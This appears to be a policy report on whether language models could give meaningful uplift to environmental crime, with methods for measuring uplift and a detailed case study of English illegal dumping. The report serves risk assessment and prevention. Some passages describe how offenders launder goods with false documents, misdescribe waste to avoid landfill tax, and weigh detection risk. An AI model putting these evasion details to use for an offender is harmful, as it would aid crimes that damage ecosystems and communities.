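# Could language models provide meaningful uplift for environmental crime?

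## What environmental crime is, and what uplift means

Environmental crime is any breach of law that harms the environment. Offenders usually do it for money, either by selling something the law protects or by avoiding the cost of treating waste properly. The four types considered here are illegal dumping, wildlife trafficking, illegal logging and pollution evasion. All four long predate language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text and answers questions on request. Whether this software makes the crimes easier to commit depends on how the crimes work and what offenders can already do without it.

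No treaty defines environmental crime. *Global Analysis on Crimes that Affect the Environment* (2025), a review of national laws by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes the legal protection of the environment as a patchwork of agreements that countries have adopted to varying degrees. *The Rise of Environmental Crime* (Nellemann, Henriksen and colleagues, 2016), an assessment for the UN Environment Programme and INTERPOL, accepts that the definition is "not universally agreed" and counts illegal fishing and mining as environmental crimes. Many officials now prefer the phrase "crimes that affect the environment". *Crimes that Affect the Environment* (2026), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group that runs undercover investigations, links this change to the many offences involved, such as fraud and corruption, that lie outside environmental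 law.

Most countries have criminal penalties for these acts. UNODC counts 169 of the UN's 193 member states with such penalties for wildlife offences, 162 for waste, 145 for forests and 144 each for air and water pollution. Fewer treat them as serious crimes, for which an offender can face four years or more in prison. Ninety-nine states do so for waste and 93 for wildlife, but only 62 for forests.

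### The four families

Illegal dumping means disposing of waste in a place or way the law forbids. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes exporters falsely labeling plastic waste as recyclable and shipping it abroad, where others dump or burn it.

Wildlife trafficking means illegally taking and trading wild animals or plants. In one case from *Nature crimes*, an overview by the wildlife trade monitor TRAFFIC, villagers in Indonesian Borneo collected pangolin scales and sold them to middlemen, who smuggled them onward for export.

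Illegal logging covers both felling trees without the right to do so and trading the resulting timber. TRAFFIC found that fraudulent transport papers help traders in Cameroon pass off illegally harvested wood as legal. This is laundering as applied to goods, which means making illegal timber, wildlife or waste appear legal, usually with false or misused documents.

Pollution evasion means breaking an emission or discharge limit and hiding the breach from the regulator. The offender is usually a licensed business. United for Wildlife's *Environmental Crime* (2026), a guide for business leaders, includes the case of Princess Cruise Lines, which deliberately polluted from its ships and covered it up. In 2016 the company agreed to pay the largest criminal penalty ever for this kind of pollution.

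### Why the same goods can be legal or illegal

Unlike heroin, timber, parrots and scrap plastic are ordinary goods with large lawful markets. When a particular log, animal or load is illegal, the reason is often something in its history that nobody can see by looking at it.

Whether taking or trading a wild species is a crime can depend on where it happens. Broad (2024), in *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Wildlife Crimes*, points out that many countries forbid harvesting inside protected areas but allow it elsewhere, and that a species may be illegal to trade in one country and legal in the next. Broad, who ran TRAFFIC for 25 years, therefore defines wildlife crime solely by national law, as "taking and trading any wild species in contravention of national law".

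In other cases, legality depends on a permit. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a treaty with 184 members, regulates cross-border trade in about 40,000 species. Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, explain that it bans international commercial trade in the roughly 1,100 species in its Appendix I and controls trade in most of the rest. There are exceptions for some antiques and farmed specimens, so a captive-bred parrot may be legal to trade when a wild-caught bird of the same species is not. Sellers exploit these exceptions, and by one estimate that Midgette and Gore cite, up to 80% of wildlife labelled as captive-bred may come illegally from the wild.

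Whether an act is a crime can also depend on a quota, a classification or a permit. The European Union limits how much of certain refrigerant gases companies may place on its market, so a cylinder sold outside the quota can be contraband even if it is identical to a legal one. Exporting old computers is lawful if they are working second-hand goods but may be illegal if they are electronic waste, and Nellemann and colleagues report that smugglers declare electronic waste as second-hand goods. A factory's discharge becomes an offence when it exceeds the limit in the factory's permit.

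In all of these cases, part of the offence lies in a document, and language models produce documents more readily than anything else. This is the main reason to take the question of uplift seriously. But an official often has to accept the document, and a bribed official may not need a convincing one. Nellemann and colleagues cite UNODC's view that corruption is the most important factor enabling the illegal wildlife and timber trades.

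### Who the offenders are

Many convicted offenders are opportunists. For UNODC's 2024 *World Wildlife Crime Report*, researchers studied convicted wildlife offenders in Indonesia. Many of those in prison appeared to have had minor roles in poaching and delivery. Most said that they had not been involved before and had wanted to supplement their main income, and most admitted knowing that the activity was illegal. These findings are preliminary and rest partly on prisoners' own accounts. There is also evidence from several countries that enforcement falls disproportionately on low-level participants, so a prison population is a poor guide to who runs the trade.

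Licensed businesses are a very different kind of offender. They have permits, sites and staff who know the rules, and they break those rules because compliance costs money. UNODC notes that corporations are often the offenders in environmental crime, but whether the law expressly makes them liable varies by type of offence. Environmental legislation does so for waste offences in 148 member states and for air pollution in 141. For forest offences, UNODC could establish express corporate liability in only 33, although it regards corporate wrongdoing as common in that sector.

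Organised networks receive the most attention in policy reports. The Environmental Investigation Agency writes that organised criminal networks "invariably" perpetrate these crimes. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Indonesian prisoners, or with the range of market structures that Midgette and Gore describe. They argue that market structure depends heavily on how durable the product is. Traffickers can store ivory for years while they wait for a better price or a less closely watched border, which favours a small number of sellers with capital. Succulent plants die in storage and transport, and many small competitors share the trade in them.

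Finally, some buyers may not know the law. In *One way AI won't ruin the world*, Bohnett (2026) gives the example of the African grey parrot, whose trade is strictly regulated, and the similar-looking brown-necked parrot, which has different protection. If inspectors need software to tell such species apart, a pet buyer can easily confuse them. A model that explains the rules to this buyer may prevent an offence, but the same explanation could be of some use to someone who intends to break them.

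### How large the problem is

Two figures recur in writing on this subject: 7 to 23 billion US dollars a year for wildlife trafficking, and up to 280 billion for "nature crimes" as a whole. TRAFFIC repeats the second without giving a source, but it almost certainly comes from *World Atlas of Illicit Flows* (Nellemann, Henriksen and colleagues, 2018), a joint publication of INTERPOL and two research organisations. The *Atlas* adds up separate estimates for six kinds of crime to reach a total of 110 to 281 billion. Most of those estimates date from the 2016 assessment or earlier.

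| Crime | Billion US dollars a year | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal logging | 51–152 | An assumed 10–30% of a wood trade worth 507 billion |
| Illegal mining | 12–48 | An assumed 1–4% of the global trade |
| Illegal fishing | 11–24 | Studies from 2008 to 2011 |
| Oil theft | 19–23 | New in the 2018 total |
| Wildlife trafficking | 7–23 | Mostly reports from 2008 to 2012 |
| Waste trafficking and dumping | 10–12 | Chiefly a US government estimate from 2000 |
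| Pollution evasion | No estimate | |
| Total as published | 110–281 | |

The total matches the four families poorly because it leaves out pollution evasion and includes fishing, mining and oil theft. About half of it is illegal logging. To estimate that part, Nellemann and colleagues multiplied 3.7 billion cubic metres of roundwood, including firewood, by an average export price of 137 dollars per cubic metre. They got a "global wood trade" of 507 billion dollars and assumed that 10 to 30% of it might be illegal. Most firewood never crosses a border, so valuing it at export prices probably inflates the result.

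The same calculation explains an apparent surge in crime. The 2016 total was 26% higher than the 2014 total, but the whole increase came from the new logging figure. The estimates for mining, waste and wildlife did not change, and the upper estimate for fishing fell. Nellemann and colleagues themselves attribute the further rise in 2018 mainly to improved estimates and intelligence and to the addition of oil. They also state that environmental crime is growing by 5 to 7% a year. The 2016 assessment bases that rate on some trade statistics, seizures and reported incidents, and describes it as difficult to estimate.

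The wildlife figure is no more reliable. In 2016 Nellemann and colleagues kept the existing range of 7 to 23 billion dollars but noted that it "needs revision". Ten years later Bohnett still gives it, crediting the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, traces the 23 billion to a 2007 TRAFFIC report, where it was an estimate of the *legal* wildlife trade. Midgette and Gore nevertheless infer that the older global estimates are probably too low, citing a more rigorous study that valued the illegal wildlife entering the United States alone at 3.2 to 4.3 billion dollars a year. They also state that no reliable global estimate exists.

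Claims about how environmental crime ranks against other crimes depend on what is counted. Full Fact's fact-check *Is the illegal trade in wildlife the fourth largest in the world?* traces one such claim to a 2011 report and finds that it holds only if fisheries and timber are counted with wildlife. Other figures grow when they are repeated. United for Wildlife puts environmental crime at approximately 300 billion dollars, citing the 2016 assessment, whose highest figure was about 258 billion. The World Bank's much larger figure of 1 to 2 trillion dollars a year for illegal logging, fishing and wildlife trade estimates damage rather than offenders' earnings. UNODC explains that more than 90% of it is the estimated value of ecosystem services that markets do not price.

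Better data would be difficult to collect. Researchers usually infer the volume of wildlife trafficking from seizures, and Broad reproduces an example of how this can mislead. Suppose that 500 shipments of ivory pass through country A, 1,000 through country B and 2,000 through country C. Country A seizes 100 and reports them all, country B seizes 200 and reports half, and country C seizes 1,000 and reports a tenth. All three appear in the statistics with 100 seizures, although four times as many shipments pass through C as through A. In practice, fewer than 40% of CITES members had submitted the required reports on illegal trade for 2016 to 2020. Even for elephants and rhinos, which researchers have studied more closely than almost any other trafficked animals, UNODC estimates illicit financial flows at anywhere from $34 million to $960 million a year, and for most species it considers such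 a calculation impossible.

Global estimates of environmental crime are too imprecise to show the effect of language models. If models increased wildlife trafficking by a tenth, the change would be undetectable, because the upper end of the estimated range is three times the lower end. Assessors have to look for the effect in particular tasks and cases.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the extra success, scale or speed that an offender gains from a language model, compared with the best tools available without it. A model may therefore answer a harmful question fluently and correctly but provide no uplift, because the offender could have found the same answer elsewhere.

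Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the same offender could do without the model, using search engines, associates, paid professionals and existing software. The baseline differs greatly between the offenders described above. A network that already employs a customs broker gains little from a chatbot that explains customs forms. A first-time seller with no such contact might gain more, and a licensed company with its own environmental lawyers might gain nothing.

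Uplift also depends on which step of the crime the model helps with. A crime script lists the steps of a crime in order, from preparation to disposal of the proceeds. For illegal timber, the steps might be finding a buyer, felling, transport, paperwork, sale and handling the money. The bottleneck is the step that most limits how often the crime succeeds or how much of it takes place. If a shortage of trucks makes transport the bottleneck, a language model that halves the time spent on paperwork will not put more timber on the market.

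A refusal test checks whether a model declines a harmful request, but not whether an answer would have helped. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how people perform a task with and without a model. Because researchers cannot ask volunteers to traffic animals, such a study would need proxy tasks, which are lawful, harmless tasks that require the same skills as a step of the crime, such as completing a genuine export form for a legal product.

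Uplift testing began with biological weapons and cyber attacks because AI developers and governments feared that a model might give a novice some of an expert's abilities. Its methods still come largely from those two fields and include randomised trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with or without a model. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published uplift study of environmental crime, although a developer may have run one privately. Published work on AI and environmental crime has focused on enforcement. *Artificial intelligence for environmental crime enforcement* (2026), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), draws on a workshop with 26 participants in Bangkok, further consultations and a literature review. Bohnett surveys tools that help inspectors screen cargo and identify species. Neither includes an experiment on what offenders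 could do with a model.

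## How to decide what would count as meaningful uplift

AI safety policies can depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining either word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for this. The developer's limits for weapons and cyber attacks both rest on "material uplift", and it proposes controlled trials to measure that uplift but gives no figure for how large a difference would count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one with a number in it.

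Before looking at any test result, an assessor needs to choose an offender, a crime, a baseline, an outcome and a size of change. A complete claim might be that access to a certain model will, within a year, increase first-time sellers' illegal parrot sales in one country by at least 20% over what they would sell using search engines and older models. Evidence could contradict this claim far more easily than the vaguer claim that language models "help wildlife traffickers".

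### Offender, crime and baseline

Uplift is better estimated for specific scenarios than averaged across all offenders, because a first-time seller and a licensed waste company need very different help. Murray and colleagues, who developed their method on cyber attacks, combine types of attacker, target and attack into scenarios. This produced 560 combinations, which they narrowed down by asking which were realistic and which had been common in the past. A similar selection would work for environmental crime. For example, a villager who sells pangolin scales to a middleman never handles export papers, so there is no need to estimate how much a model would help him with them. Murray and colleagues accept that choosing scenarios this way favours familiar crimes over new ones.

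Whether a model counts as providing meaningful uplift can depend on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers comparing a new model either with web searches or with other language models, and warns that comparing it with other models could let total risk grow rapidly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator objects only to models that increase the amount of a crime by 10% over the best existing model. Ten successive releases that each increase it by 5% more than the one before would all pass, and together they would increase it by 63%.

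A fixed date prevents this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a safety policy, measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But a fixed date cannot show whether releasing one more model makes any difference. If offenders can already download an equally useful model, withholding a new one may protect very little. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. A government that wants to know how language models as a whole have affected the parrot trade can use the 2021 baseline, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to compare it with current models.

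Search engines complicate both comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so people who are meant to work without AI may be using it anyway.

In addition to websites and software, the baseline for environmental crime has to include people who can help an offender, such as a relative with a truck, a freight agent or an official who takes bribes. If corruption matters as much to the wildlife and timber trades as UNODC believes, a study that compares a chatbot only with a search engine will probably overstate uplift.

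### Which outcome to measure

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method of Murray and colleagues and separates three ways AI can help attackers: their attacks succeed more often, they launch more attacks, or they can take on larger and better-defended victims. For environmental crime, the useful outcomes to measure are the success rate, the volume of illegal goods or waste, the offender's costs, the chance of detection and the number of new offenders.

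These outcomes can change independently. If a model lowers an offender's costs but leaves the volume unchanged, whether that counts as uplift depends on what the assessor set out to measure. For most environmental agencies, that would be volume.

### Writing the crime as a script

To find the bottleneck, an assessor first needs a crime script. The criminologist Derek Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). Schank and Abelson had used it to explain how people handle routine situations. Someone who knows the restaurant script, for example, knows to find a table, order, eat and pay before leaving. Scripts have roles, props and locations, and they can be general or specific. There can be one script for fast food restaurants and another for expensive ones.

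Cornish developed crime scripts to help prevent crime, since each step in a script is a place where somebody could intervene. His script for professional car theft runs from the theft through concealment, disguise and marketing to disposal. A table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, based on his work, matches the steps of a car theft with countermeasures, such as barriers at car park exits and surveillance of places where thieves abandon vehicles. An assessor of uplift can keep the steps but replace the countermeasures with how often offenders now fail at each step and whether a language model could change that.

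People tend to know most about the steps of a crime that concern their own work. Cornish observes that police who want to identify stolen cars pay more attention to how thieves disguise them than to information that might prevent thefts. Similarly, environmental inspectors see documents every day but may seldom see a felling crew or a bribe. A script based mainly on their experience could make paperwork look more important than it is and so exaggerate what a language model can do.

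Cornish also distinguishes between knowing facts and knowing how to carry out a procedure, which takes practice. A chatbot can give a novice the facts immediately, but the novice would still need to practice catching a bird and keeping it alive.

### When every step has to succeed

Three simple calculations show how help with one part of a crime affects the whole. The numbers in these calculations and in the examples that follow are invented. In the first calculation, an illegal sale has five steps that must all succeed, and a language model helps with documents and finding a buyer.

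| Step | Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Most that perfecting this step could multiply the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the goods | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Preparing documents | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Transport | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Finding a buyer | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Receiving payment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Whole sale | 13.6% | 17.4% | |

Multiplying the five rates gives the success rate of the whole sale, which rises from 13.6% to 17.4%, a relative increase of 28%. The model makes two steps almost certain to succeed, but more than four in five attempts still fail, mostly because the offender cannot obtain the goods. Raising only the success rate of that step, from 0.30 to 0.40, would increase the total from 13.6% to 18.1%, more than both of the model's improvements together.

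No success rate can exceed 1, so improving a step that succeeds at rate *p* can multiply the total by at most 1/*p*, which gives the last column. In their work on cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. Perfecting such a step would add less than 18% to the total.

Multiplying average rates gives the wrong answer when the steps are not independent. Suppose that half of all offenders have a protector in government and pass each of two checks 90% of the time, while the rest pass each check 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 70% for each check, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 49% of offenders pass both. The true figure is 53%, because offenders who pass one check are more likely to pass the other. A model that writes better documents may help the unprotected offenders a good deal without helping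 the protected ones at all.

Offenders may also have several ways of completing a step. Suppose an offender can try both a bribe, which works in 60% of cases, and a false document, which works in 50%, to complete the documents step. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. If a model raises the false document's success rate to 70%, the success rate for the whole step rises to only 88%, a gain of 8 percentage points rather than 20.

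Repeated attempts can instead make a model's help more important. An offender who fails to catch an animal today can try again tomorrow, and with a 30% chance each time, he will succeed at least once in three tries 66% of the time. Perfecting this step could then multiply his overall chance of success by at most 1.52, down from 3.33, and paperwork accounts for more of the remaining failures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes the rule that every step must succeed as a first-order approximation. The rule leaves out partial success and steps that help an offender but are not essential.

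### When capacity sets the limit

For a continuing business, the amount sold each month may matter more than the chance that any one deal succeeds. Suppose a trafficking group's suppliers can deliver 10 animals a month and its clerk can complete the papers for 25. If a language model doubles the clerk's capacity to 50, the group still sells only 10, because the step with the smallest capacity limits sales.

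That result holds only while supply limits sales. If the suppliers could deliver 40 animals, paperwork would limit sales to 25, and the same model would raise sales to 40.

The calculation ignores how offenders adapt. Cornish describes criminal decisions as routine yet "flexibly responsive". The clerk used to spend 40% of his month on papers for 10 animals and now spends 20%. If he uses the free time to find another supplier who can deliver two animals a month, sales rise by a fifth. The group might instead cut his hours and offer hunters more money. Before concluding that faster paperwork has no effect, an assessor should check what else the offender could do with the time or money saved.

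Some researchers identify bottlenecks by the resources each step requires. Murray and colleagues describe an approach for cyber attacks that treats any step needing at least 10% of the total resources as a bottleneck. By that standard, paperwork could be a bottleneck for the trafficking group even though it does not limit sales. The measure is useful for finding savings, but it can mislead an assessor who wants to know whether the group will sell more animals.

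### When the risk of detection deters offenders

Neither calculation so far includes the decision whether to commit the crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated it like other economic choices, in which people offend if they expect to gain more than from other uses of their time and resources.

Suppose a truck driver gains 2,500 dollars from each load of waste he dumps illegally, and the authorities catch him 2% of the time. When they do, he loses the 2,500 dollars and pays a penalty of 20,000. His expected gain per load is 0.98 × 2,500 − 0.02 × 20,000, which is 2,050 dollars. If a language model halved the chance of detection to 1%, his expected gain would rise by 11%, to 2,275 dollars. Even if enforcement disappeared, he would gain only 22% more than he does now.

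Help with avoiding detection is therefore worth little to an offender who already faces almost no risk. It is worth more when enforcement is stronger. At a 20% chance of detection, the driver would lose an average of 2,000 dollars per load by dumping. Halving the chance to 10% would turn that loss into an average gain of 250 dollars. With these numbers, dumping is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below about 11%, and a model would matter most to offenders whose chance of detection is near that level.

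A small change can also draw in people who do not yet offend. Another driver, who could earn 2,200 dollars from lawful work in the same time, would refuse to dump waste at a 2% risk of detection but agree at 1%. His decision depends on what he believes the risk is, so a chatbot that wrongly reassured him would have the same effect as a real drop in risk.

The calculation assumes that offenders care only about average gains. Becker thought that many preferred risk, because American data on seven serious crimes suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Those crimes included robbery and burglary, so a licensed company with a reputation to protect may well behave differently. Inspectors may also respond to a fall in detection by checking more loads, which would cancel part of the driver's advantage.

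### Many offenders and new ones

A small effect on each offender can add up. If 20,000 small sellers each make two illegal sales a year, a 5% increase adds 2,000 sales. A single network that makes 500 sales a year would add only 250 even if its sales rose by half.

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the number of offenders, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm from each success. If 1,000 people each attempt the five-step sale four times a year, with a success rate of 13.6%, they complete 544 sales. Suppose language models raise the success rate to 17.4%, the yearly attempts per person to five and the number of people to 1,200. Sales would rise to about 1,045. None of the three increases is larger than 28%, but together they almost double sales. The capacity limit still applies, so if hunters can supply only 600 animals, sales stop at 600.

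The three increases may also have a common cause, since a crime that succeeds more often should attract more people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not include this link.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a way to estimate the number of newcomers. It compares the time novices would need to cause harm with the time they are willing to spend. Suppose that, of 10,000 people tempted by a crime, 100 would spend at least 100 hours learning how to commit it and 300 would spend at least 40. A model that cuts the learning time from 100 hours to 40 would triple the number of offenders, even if none of them performed better than earlier offenders did. An experiment that measures only how well volunteers perform would miss this increase. Safeguards reduce the number of offenders because novices have to spend time looking for gaps in them.

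Whether such newcomers exist is a separate question for each crime. UNODC's study of Indonesian prisoners suggests that newcomers can be numerous, but a lack of information probably hadn't kept them out of minor roles in poaching and delivery.

### How large a change matters

OpenAI's published thresholds were written for disasters. The *Preparedness Framework* reserves its closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe and could not have happened with existing tools. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower limit of more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in losses from a single incident. Neither document lists environmental crime among its categories. OpenAI's numbers may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting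 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

Illegally dumped toxic waste could conceivably kill more than 50 people, but most environmental crime does its damage through many small offences. A truckload of timber, for example, comes nowhere near a billion dollars. Harms below these thresholds can still be important, and OpenAI states that its safeguards also address many less severe harms, but an assessor of environmental crime has to set a separate threshold.

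OpenAI's descriptions of its risk levels are more useful here than its numbers. For biological and chemical weapons, the level above "minor uplift" begins when a model enables novices to create a known threat. For cyber attacks, it begins when a model removes a bottleneck that prevents attackers from operating on a larger scale. By analogy, uplift for environmental crime would be meaningful if a model enabled newcomers to complete a crime they otherwise could not, or removed a bottleneck that prevented existing offenders from operating on a larger scale.

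*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing how a model changes what people do rather than reducing uplift to a single yes or no. That is good advice for running a study, but someone still has to decide whether the findings justify restricting a model. Choosing a threshold in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result.

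A percentage alone would be a poor threshold, because harm does not always rise in proportion to the number of offences. Becker considered it plausible that each additional offence eventually does more harm than the last, and rare species are a clear example. Suppose that a model leads poachers to take 20 more animals a year. If they are songbirds from a population of 2 million, with 100,000 already trapped each year, the catch rises by 0.02%, which nobody would notice. If they are tortoises from a population of 200 that had been growing by 15 a year, the population starts to shrink by 5 a year. Extinction is also irreversible, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives weight to harms that nobody can remedy. An assessor could reasonably set the songbird threshold as a percentage of the yearly catch, but the tortoise threshold would have to be a number of animals.

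## What limits illegal waste dumping and waste trafficking

Waste is unusual because customers pay to have it taken away. Offenders therefore receive the money before they dispose of anything, and they profit by not spending it on lawful disposal. Unlike wildlife traffickers, they do not need a buyer and can complete the crime by simply leaving the waste somewhere.

Much of the best evidence comes from England, including surveys by the Environment Agency, the national regulator, and the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee's *Serious and organised waste crime* (2025), a letter to ministers after a parliamentary inquiry. Fly-tipping, the British name for dumping waste on land illegally, is usually small in scale. Illegal waste sites are larger operations that take in repeated loads. Waste traffickers ship waste across borders. At licensed landfills, some offenders misdescribe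 waste as a type that is taxed less.

### What an offender saves

In England and Northern Ireland, landfill operators pay tax on each tonne they bury and pass the cost on to customers. The government's *Landfill Tax rates* lists the tax from April 2026 as £130.75 per tonne for most waste and £8.65 for inert material, such as rock and soil. Illegal dumping avoids both the tax and the landfill's own charge. Misdescribing ordinary waste as inert saves £122.10 per tonne, or about £1.2 million on 10,000 tonnes.

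The Treasury had considered merging the two rates, which would have removed most of the reason to misdescribe waste. According to *Landfill Tax*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the government dropped this idea in its autumn 2025 budget and raised both rates by the same number of pounds. The gap between them is therefore unchanged from a year earlier.

In the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Donald Macphail of the waste company Veolia put the cost of lawfully disposing of a full articulated lorry load at about £2,500. Illegal operators' prices are harder to establish, but an operator who charged half as much would still keep most of the £1,250 after paying for fuel and a driver. In one case, the operator of an illegal site on a former Suffolk airfield made £71,000 and received a suspended prison sentence and a £10,000 fine,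 according to *Waste operator sentenced after making £71k from airfield dumping*, a November 2026 article on the trade news site letsrecycle.com.

### How much waste is involved

The usual official estimate is that a fifth of England's waste, about 38 million tonnes a year, is handled illegally at some point. *National waste crime survey* (Parr and Hess, 2025) asked 351 people in the waste industry what percentage of waste in their own sector they thought was illegally managed. The average answer was 20%, but a few people answered more than 90%, and the median was only 10%, which would imply about 19 million tonnes a year.

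Only 3.3% of those invited to the survey by email replied, and people who had experienced waste crime had more reason to reply. Some may also have known that the previous survey's estimate was 18%, which could have influenced their answers. The survey is good evidence that people in the industry consider waste crime common, but it cannot establish how much waste is involved.

### The steps of the crime

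Illegal operators first need to find customers with waste to remove. *Waste crime*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who led several studies of the trade, describes how small operators do this through online adverts. In 2021, 63% of businesses offering to handle waste in England appeared to be unregistered. On one advertising platform, a handful of people or organisations had probably placed about 40% of more than 10,000 adverts. Finding customers takes little specialist knowledge because they want a low price and often do not check who they are hiring. Larger quantities may require contacts. *Waste broker given suspended sentence over multi-site waste crime*, a December 2026 article on letsrecycle.com, reports that a Devon man arranged the dumping of thousands of tonnes at three sites.

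Offenders need physical means to move waste, but the amount of waste varies enormously. The official publication *Fly-tipping statistics for England, 2024 to 2025* shows that about half of incidents involved no more than would fit in a car boot, and only 4% involved a tipper lorry load or more. But offenders dumped more than 30,000 tonnes at Hoad's Wood, a protected woodland in Kent, between 2020 and 2023. That would have taken more than 1,500 lorry trips at 20 tonnes a load.

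A large dumping operation needs land it can return to, while fly-tippers can use any quiet road. Witnesses told the Lords committee that offenders lease warehouses, fill them and disappear, and that some rent farmland. The Environment Agency's *Waste crime pre-questions* (2026), a letter to the same committee, reports 537 active illegal sites in March 2026 and lists 14 that held 20,000 tonnes or more. The largest held about 280,000 tonnes, according to a correction in the agency's *Waste Data* (2026).

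Handling waste lawfully also requires paperwork. Carriers must register, sites need a permit or an exemption, and a transfer note describes each load. A fly-tipper can ignore all of these requirements, but an offender who uses a licensed landfill cannot, because the description of the load determines the tax.

Payment is rarely an obstacle for small operators, because many of their customers pay in cash and get no receipt. Larger profits are harder to hide. The Joint Unit for Waste Crime (2026), a taskforce of regulators, police and tax officials, reports that its partners froze £600,000 belonging to one person who ran several licensed sites.

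### How often offenders are caught

The figures below come from the fly-tipping statistics, the government's *Waste Crime Action Plan* (2026) and the Lords committee.

| Offence | Known scale | Prosecutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-tipping handled by local authorities, year to March 2025 | 1.26 million incidents | 1,377 | Average court fine of £539; 13 custodial sentences |
| Waste crime handled by the Environment Agency, July 2024 to December 2025 | 1,205 illegal sites stopped | 122 | 10 immediate custodial sentences |
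| Landfill tax fraud | About £150 million of tax unpaid in 2023–24 | No convictions as of October 2025 | Tax officials use civil powers to recover money |

Local authorities brought roughly one prosecution for every 900 fly-tipping incidents. They won 99% of these cases, so most fly-tippers escape punishment because they are never taken to court. Local authorities also issued 69,000 fixed penalty notices, fewer than a third of them specifically for fly-tipping.

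Sources differ on the number of prosecutions for larger offences, but it is small compared with the number of reports. The Lords committee's table lists 156 prosecutions by the Environment Agency in the three years to March 2025, while the agency's *Waste crime*, a public consultation page, lists 211 for the same period. The agency received more than 24,000 reports in those years, and respondents to Parr and Hess's survey estimated that only 27% of incidents are reported to it.

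Enforcement has recently become stronger. Successful prosecutions over illegal sites rose from 42 in 2021 to a peak of 82 in 2024, then fell to 68 in 2025, according to *Fly-tipping* (Creagh, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. Circular Online's *Environment Agency maps 10,238 suspected waste-crime reports* reports that the Environment Agency stopped activity at 224 high-risk sites in 2025–26, against a target of 90. The government has promised the agency another £45 million over three years for work on waste crime.

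### Do trucks and land matter more than information?

The history of the largest sites suggests that the offenders did not depend on staying hidden. Tree felling at Hoad's Wood was reported in 2020, but the Environment Agency did not obtain an order restricting access until January 2024. The Joint Unit for Waste Crime describes another site, run by a family with a criminal history, that had caused the agency problems for more than a decade. Advice on avoiding detection is of little use to people who face so little risk, as the earlier deterrence calculation suggests.

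The authorities finally closed the family's site by seizing and destroying 23 heavy lorries, blocking access to the land and keeping police at the entrance for three weeks. After the family's companies went bankrupt, the Insolvency Service seized the land and sold it. The taskforce describes its general aim as making crime "physically and financially impossible".

Parr and Hess's respondents also cited money and weak enforcement most often when asked what motivates waste crime. They chose the size of the gain (84%), the low likelihood of detection (77%) and the low likelihood of penalties (68%). Most respondents were competitors or victims of offenders, so their answers are informed guesses about other people's motives.

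A more serious problem with this evidence is that known cases could make waste crime look cruder than it is. A field full of rubbish is easy to find, but a load with a plausible false description may pass through a licensed site unnoticed. People in the industry estimated that 25% of waste organisations misdescribe waste, 20% run illegal sites and 12% carry out large-scale fly-tipping.

### The case for paperwork

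An offender who can pass as a legitimate business gains access to better customers and licensed sites. The taskforce reports that organised groups increasingly operate like legitimate waste companies. Some of its successes came from removing offenders' official status. It cancelled one group's carrier registrations, and it suspended permits and removed exemptions in acting against the person whose money its partners froze. Registration and permits must have been of some use to these offenders, or losing them would not have mattered.

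The description of a waste load also matters, because some recipients check it. Among survey respondents who understood their legal duties, 52% had turned away waste they suspected broke the rules. A more convincing description might have got some of those loads accepted.

Until recently, the documents were so easy to obtain that they probably stopped few offenders. A minister told the Lords committee that somebody had registered a dead dog as a waste carrier. Dan Cooke of the Chartered Institution of Wastes Management, a professional body, told the committee that good landfill operators easily spot misdescribed waste, while criminal ones let it in. Offenders therefore need a document only for the file if the operator is complicit, but otherwise they have to get the load itself past an inspection.

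Planned reforms could make paperwork a bigger obstacle. Under the action plan, carriers would need permits, and related offences would carry prison sentences of up to five years. Digital waste tracking would replace paper records, and the government planned to make it mandatory for licensed receiving sites in October 2026. Offenders would then have more reason to seek help with applications and records.

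Good writing may be of limited use against a system that lets officials compare records from different sources. In a trial in eastern England, software compared applications for lorry licences with the registers of waste carriers and permit holders. Within a week it flagged a company that had secretly moved its lorries to a new base. Offenders who never register would leave no such records, and Macphail warned that digital tracking could fail if only responsible firms used it.

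### Shipments abroad

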